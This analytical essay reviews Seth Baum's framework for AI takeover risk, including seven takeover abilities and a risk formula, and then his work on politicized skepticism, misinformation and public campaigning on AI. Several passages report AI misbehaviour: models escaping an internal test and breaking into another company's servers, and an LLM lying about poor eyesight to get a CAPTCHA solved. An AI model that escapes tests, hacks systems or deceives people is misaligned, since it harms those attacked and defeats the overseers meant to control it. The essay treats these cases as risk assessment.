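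Baum then listed seven characteristics that AI might need for a takeover catastrophe. Six are abilities, drawn mainly from Bostrom's book, and the seventh concerns goals. He stresses that nobody knows whether all seven are necessary or whether together they would be enough.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Baum's 2024 verdict on LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own cognitive abilities | Large gap; shown only in narrow domains |
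| Strategizing | Planning toward distant goals against intelligent opposition | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, with important limits |
| Hacking | Exploiting security flaws for its own ends | Useful as a tool for people, not shown to act alone |
| Technology research | Leading the creation of new technologies | A tool for human scientists |
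| Economic productivity | Earning resources or making human labor unnecessary | Some promise, but a limited contribution |
| Dangerous goals | Pursuing aims that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unresolved |

The formula that connects them is

R = Pₜ × Pₖ

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe. Pₜ is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. Pₖ is the probability of catastrophe if the AI is able to take over, which depends on its goals. Baum did not assign numbers to these variables. He judged Pₜ to be low, perhaps very low, for the LLMs of the time, but not zero, because LLMs might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and because takeover might require less than he supposed.

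As an example with invented numbers, if Pₜ is 1 percent and Pₖ is 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 percent. If Pₜ rises to 20 percent, the risk rises to 10 percent without any change in the AI's goals.

In practice, an AI's goals might also become more dangerous. An LLM that understood the world might see a reason to take it over. Baum considers the hopeful idea that LLMs only recognize patterns in text and have no notion of a world they could seize, but an LLM like that probably couldn't take over anyway. So the best argument for a low Pₖ applies mostly to systems whose Pₜ is already low, and it offers little reassurance as AI improves. Baum's website now says that LLMs fell short on all seven characteristics, which is more reassuring about goals than the paper was.

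### The 2024 verdicts in late 2026

Baum considered strategizing arguably the most important ability, and his evidence that LLMs lacked it was strong at the time. Researchers had asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with a hint about the format, it gave "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have found long proofs of famous conjectures. LLMs no longer fail at basic planning, but neither of these achievements involves outmaneuvering a determined human opponent, which is part of Baum's definition of strategizing.

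Baum's assessment of intelligence amplification has aged similarly. He cited experiments in which LLMs improved themselves using data they had generated, including one that produced a million coding problems and solutions. He found these limited, and said he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs were doing most of the work at the frontier of LLM research. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Baum's condition still isn't clearly met, because people direct that research and pay for the computers, but AI is far closer to meeting it than in 2024. ASI-PATH also allowed for a seed AI that was below human level at most things but exceptionally good at coding and AI research. Today's systems fit that description better than those that existed when Barrett and Baum wrote it.

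Baum distinguished between a hacking tool that people use and a system that carries out operations by itself. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test, in which researchers had deliberately turned off the safeguards, and broken into another company's servers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called this the first cyberattack conceived and executed by AI. LLMs can no longer be described as mere tools, but one success in a test is far short of the sustained hacking that a takeover might require.

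The 2024 evidence on LLMs' ability to do technology research included Meta's Galactica, a scientific LLM that the company took offline after three days because it made up science. AI's recent results in mathematics make that example look dated, although proving theorems is different from developing weapons or surveillance systems without human help. Social manipulation and economic productivity were already the strongest areas in 2024. In one test, an LLM had persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Baum doubted that LLMs could automate a whole economy, because they made things up and planned poorly. Full automation remains far off, but more than a billion people now use AI.

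Baum expected several things to hold LLMs back, including a shortage of good training text, the cost of computing and possible limits of deep learning. He also thought the greater danger might come from broader systems that combine LLMs with other software. The second view has proved more accurate, since today's agents are LLMs connected to tools that let them act.

In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, an April 2025 commentary, Baum was still skeptical, because of the "bags of heuristics" theory of how LLMs work. On this theory, an LLM contains a huge number of narrow rules of thumb and no coherent picture of the world. It would be like someone who has memorized hundreds of routes through a city but has no map, and who can reach the station on an ordinary day but gets lost when a bridge closes. A takeover would involve many unexpected obstacles, because people would be trying to stop it.

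The theory could be right about what happens inside LLMs and still poorly predict what they can do. LLMs have produced new mathematical proofs, which they can't have simply memorized, so either they have something closer to a world model or a large enough set of heuristics can achieve much of what a world model would. Baum's own method favors judging systems by their abilities, whether or not they "really" understand the world.

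### Are the warning signs here?

In 2024, Baum advised watching for increases in the six abilities and being ready to respond, possibly by halting further development until the danger had passed. He thought more extreme measures were unjustified at that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide moratorium on new LLMs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers. Baum objected that this could raise the risk of nuclear war, since some of the countries that develop AI have nuclear weapons.

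There is a good case that the time for stronger measures has come. Baum wrote that a significant change in the warning signs could justify more aggressive government measures, and that these had to come early because a takeover would probably be irreversible. Since then, AI's planning and hacking abilities and its role in AI research have changed significantly. Christiano, whose gradual scenario Baum used, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

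However, better abilities don't amount to an ability to take over the world. People can still switch these systems off, and the attack by OpenAI's models happened in a test with the safeguards turned off. Baum discussed the recent security incidents and the US government's response in a July 2026 commentary, *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*. On his website that month, he still called an imminent takeover unlikely, while admitting to "some worrying uncertainty". Halting development would also have large downsides, including the loss of any good the next systems might do.

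The first case is stronger on Baum's own terms. Warning signs can change enough to call for more than monitoring even if a takeover is unlikely, though the response need not be a halt, let alone airstrikes. Baum never said how much change would count as significant or which measure should follow from which sign, so people who accept his framework can disagree about what the same evidence calls for.

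Waiting for clearer signs also works only if somebody recognizes them in time. The National Academies have warned that AI's cyber abilities are developing faster than the means to measure them. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, but others did not.

The US government's response to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 suggests what can happen without a threshold agreed in advance. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable it worldwide. The government reversed the decision 18 days later. AEI, a Washington think tank, described the overall response as "a bit of whiplash". *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argued that future AI risks will be harder to handle by improvising.

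## Lessons from tobacco, climate and social psychology for AI debates

Baum has also studied how people argue about AI, and he sees many parallels with the debate over global warming. He wrote in GCRI's *October Newsletter* of 2018 that very profitable industries drive a catastrophic risk in both cases. Scholars had studied the climate debate in great detail but had barely looked at the AI debate. Baum published two papers that year to help fill the gap, and Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted both in *AI and the Singularity*.

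### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which people voice to understand a topic better, from politicized skepticism, which they voice in public to achieve something else, such as heading off a regulation. The distinction is blurry because one remark can serve both purposes and people can sincerely hold a doubt that happens to suit their employer.

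Baum's main precedent is tobacco. In 1954 the US tobacco industry set up a research committee under C. C. Little, a well-known geneticist who blamed cancer on genetic weakness. The evidence that smoking caused cancer was already substantial, though less conclusive than it is now. The companies only had to keep up the impression that scientists disagreed, and this helped them avoid lawsuits and regulation for decades. The US government sued in 1999, and in 2006 a federal court ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

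Other industries copied the approach. Baum cites a study finding that ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. He also cites the environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean, who reported that the tuna industry spent $25 million on advertisements attacking mercury research by him and others. That was more than all the grant money he had ever received to study mercury.

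Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. They had reason to worry, since Britain's Science Research Council had slashed its support for AI after a critical report in 1973, and interest slumped again in the late 1980s. The psychologist Steven Pinker had dismissed superintelligence on weak grounds, perhaps because it didn't fit his story of human progress, although Baum acknowledged that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also expressed doubts. The debate was still mostly civil. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologized after publishing a quotation that compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump.

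Baum expected more politicized skepticism if AGI became profitable and governments threatened to restrict it. Only two of the 45 AGI projects he had counted dismissed the risk, but ExxonMobil's scientists had also accepted climate science while the company's advertisements questioned it. He gave four reasons why such a campaign could work even better for AI than for tobacco:

- The people who know the technology best are the ones building it, and they have a direct interest in avoiding restrictions. It is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had done the research on cancer.
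- Many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence for reasons of their own, so a company could find persuasive skeptics without paying them.
- The uncertainty is very hard to resolve. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, but AI projections depend on what intelligence is, and testing a dangerous superintelligence might itself cause the catastrophe.
- Some AI companies, such as Facebook and Google, have great influence over what the public reads.

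Baum allowed that superintelligence might never arrive or might be harmless, and that regulating it might do more harm than good, in which case politicized skepticism could even be useful. He also saw that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as an oil company might advertise the solar panels on its headquarters.

### What happened when regulation became likely

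Baum was right that AI companies and their investors would spend heavily to avoid regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring the largest AI developers to have safety plans.

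But their main arguments have differed from the tobacco industry's. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. A tobacco executive needed people to doubt that cigarettes cause cancer, but an AI executive can agree that AI is dangerous and say that this is why America has to build it first. Doubt is still part of the debate, though. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said that "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, and he may well have believed it.

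Baum's worry about self-interested experts has proved only partly justified, because some of the most prominent warnings have come from people who build AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) describes mounting warnings from AI companies and their workers. In February 2026 Anthropic also donated $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

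Some critics think the warnings are a kind of marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Strict safety rules may also suit companies that can afford to follow them, and in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favor. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that talk of extinction had returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. He also argued that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and that mundane losses are far more likely than extinction.

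The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Benthall acknowledges that the concern is old and helped motivate many of the companies' founders. Baum expected shareholder pressure to push companies to play down risks. A reputation for building dangerous products can also hurt a company's business, as Anthropic found with the export controls on Fable. A warning can be both sincere and good for business, and neither fact shows whether it is true.

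Baum's own label has a similar weakness, because it depends on motives that outsiders can rarely see. Someone who has read about the tobacco companies may start to dismiss every doubter as paid, and so miss evidence about how AI fails in practice. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that failed partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This evidence is useful even if it also pleases companies that want lighter rules.

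Baum wanted honest skeptics to know about politicized skepticism so they could avoid speaking where others would exploit their remarks. But he also likened Pinker to well-known political skeptics because Pinker was a senior scholar from an unrelated field, which is also true of many honest people. The ExxonMobil study used a better method, comparing what the company told the public with what its staff told one another. The same comparison could expose false alarm as well as false doubt, but few outsiders have seen the AI companies' internal documents.

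### Why false claims are hard to correct

Baum's second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is about remedies for misinformation, meaning false or inaccurate information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In GCRI's summary of the paper, Baum says misinformation could lead people to build a dangerous superintelligence or keep them from building a safe one that could have prevented some other catastrophe.

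Corrections often fail because people don't erase a false belief when they learn that it is false. In early experiments, people heard a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They could say so when asked, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Memory has to be stable as well as up to date, so people keep the old information along with the correction. They may also remember a claim but forget that it was refuted.

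Baum therefore puts prevention first, although he admits that researchers have studied it much less than correction. His running example is Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI, because it would be commercially dubious and the concept was barely coherent. One of the projects on Baum's list was at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. Baum allowed that Pinker may honestly not have known, but called the rest of the statement clearly false. This is fair about the existence of projects but less fair about their commercial prospects, which were still a matter of opinion in 2018, although Pinker's opinion looks much weaker now.

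Someone might have prevented the mistake by explaining the field to Pinker. Climate scientists have done this for television weather forecasters, whom the public trusts on climate even though their expertise is in weather. Baum thinks AI researchers who don't work on AGI are in much the same position.

If education fails, critics can hurt the reputations of people who make errors. Baum suggested spreading the message that Pinker, who had just published *Enlightenment Now*, was "unenlightened about AI". His best evidence is an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who sent letters to randomly chosen US state legislators about the harm that fact-checkers could do to their reputations and electoral chances. Those legislators then made significantly fewer false statements. Professors don't face elections, though, and Baum warned that a professional contrarian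 might enjoy the criticism.

Baum also suggested that employees put pressure on their companies, as Google's staff did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Journalists could cover real disagreements, such as how to regulate AI, instead of staging a debate about settled facts. He expected less from the courts. The tobacco case took ten years, including the appeal, and began only after decades of deception.

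Once a false claim has spread, Baum recommends several ways to correct it:

- Build agreement among experts and publicize it, since people are more likely to accept climate science when they know that scientists agree.
- Address people's reasons for resisting the truth. An AI researcher who fears for the field's reputation may listen more willingly to someone who first acknowledges its achievements.
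- Warn people about a false claim before they hear it, and explain why others are spreading it.
- Explain in detail what is wrong, what is right and why.

To correct Pinker's claim, a detailed explanation would name some AGI projects and describe their work. Baum advised against just calling the claim false, because repeating it might strengthen people's belief in it. Later experiments have seldom found this "backfire effect", so his caution now looks excessive, but an explanation still gives people something else to believe instead.

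Baum uses the word "misinformation" too broadly when he applies it to open questions. For example, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the treacherous turn. Only one of them can be right about any given system, and Baum writes that the other view would qualify as misinformation. That follows from the definition, but nobody can act on it without knowing which view is wrong. Baum and his co-authors favored Goertzel's view in 2017. If people had treated Bostrom's as misinformation, they would have suppressed a warning that looks much stronger now that LLMs are better at deception. Baum says, though, that unresolved claims need more careful analysis and research. It would be safer to call them disputed and reserve reputational punishment for claims that the evidence already refutes.

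### Meeting people where they are

People who accept the facts may still not care enough to act. Many advocates argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of the vast number of people who might live in the far future. In a 2015 paper, Baum pointed out that this argument leaves many people unmoved and that most of the useful measures don't depend on it. Some catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them protects people alive today. Other measures, such as saving energy, are worthwhile anyway because they cut costs. He accepted that a few measures make sense only for the sake of the far future.

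Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They add that a democratic government can't base its policy on the far-future argument, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Like Baum's point about what motivates people, their argument about what governments can justify implies that an advocate can leave the far future out of most conversations.

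In 2017 Baum applied the same thinking to AI researchers. Rules and incentives can push them toward safer designs, but he argued that making them want to build AI that benefits society is at least as important. Researchers who resent a rule may look for ways around it. He drew on environmental psychology, which studies, among other things, why people choose to protect the environment.

In 2018 Baum proposed a truce between the near-term faction, who focus on the harms of existing AI, and the long-term faction, who focus on the risks of much more advanced AI. He thought this split mattered less than whether people build AI for the intellectual challenge or for the good of society. A legal duty to test systems before release, for example, could help with both biased hiring software and a future superintelligence. He also thought advocates should often emphasize near-term AI, because more researchers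 and officials are interested in it.

Near-term critics have reason to be wary of this offer. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, has argued that superintelligence distracts from the problems of existing AI, especially systems that worsen inequality. Attention and research money are limited, and a company can look responsible by talking about a future AI takeover while its current products do harm. Baum's truce works well for measures that help with both problems, but a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between them.

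Recent evidence supports his advice about where to start. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. More than 1,800 people signed the petition and stopped the project. Signing a petition is much easier than attending a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

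The factions can at least sign the same document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. It is unclear whether they would stay united if they had to choose between protecting jobs and preventing an AI takeover.

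Baum also looked for common ground in other papers. In 2020 he proposed "medium-term" AI, between today's systems and the most advanced ones, as a subject both factions have reason to care about. A 2021 paper on corporate governance covers nine types of people and organizations, inside and outside a company, that can steer its AI work toward the public interest. In another 2021 paper, Robert de Neufville and Baum applied the social science of collective action to problems such as dangerous races to build advanced AI.

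### From advising officials to organizing citizens

Baum wrote most of this work for experts and decision-makers. His 2018 paper on misinformation lists the important audiences in rough order, with the general public last, after AI developers, their funders and regulators, corporations, and thought leaders. Since 2025 he has given the public a far larger role.

The change began with the 2024 US election and the Trump administration that followed. Baum feared they had raised the risks of catastrophe and of losing democracy, and he responded with a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk. He traces many of the country's problems to around the 1970s, when Americans became more individualistic, more accepting of inequality and less active in civic life. In January 2026 he wrote about research finding that many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic, a view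 that warnings about a future catastrophe have to compete with. In May he returned to a theme of his tobacco paper, the power of moneyed interests to block good policy.

In his April 2026 commentary, *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, Baum described mixed progress over the previous year and set out a strategy that accounts for the difficult political situation in the US.

By July 2026 Baum had concluded that his career had, in some respects, contributed to the decline of democracy. Risk experts like him usually give politically neutral advice directly to officials. He now thinks this leaves ordinary citizens out of policymaking and too few people organized to push back when officials go wrong. He wants experts to help citizens organize and campaign, and to inform the campaigns' demands with their knowledge.

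Baum thinks citizens who campaigned for nuclear arms control in the 1980s helped end the Cold War. He writes that climate advocates in the 2010s fell short while they worked mainly with insiders, and succeeded after they engaged the grassroots. He also approves of public opposition to data centers, which is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models. But he admits that citizens can campaign for the wrong thing, such as when they oppose nuclear power.

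These cases are better evidence that citizens can change policy than that expert advice weakened democracy. The Cold War and the decline in civic life that Baum describes both had many causes, and technical advice to officials was probably a minor one. His criticism is more convincing as a claim that experts missed an opportunity, since they could have helped build public support and mostly didn't try.

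The new strategy also conflicts with some of Baum's earlier advice. In 2018 he wanted to keep AI out of partisan politics, because partisan bills are harder to pass in the US. He now calls the Trump administration "a major problem", which may make it harder to recruit the president's supporters. They would be useful allies because a campaign to stop a data center needs neighbors of both parties, who can join without having an opinion about superintelligence.
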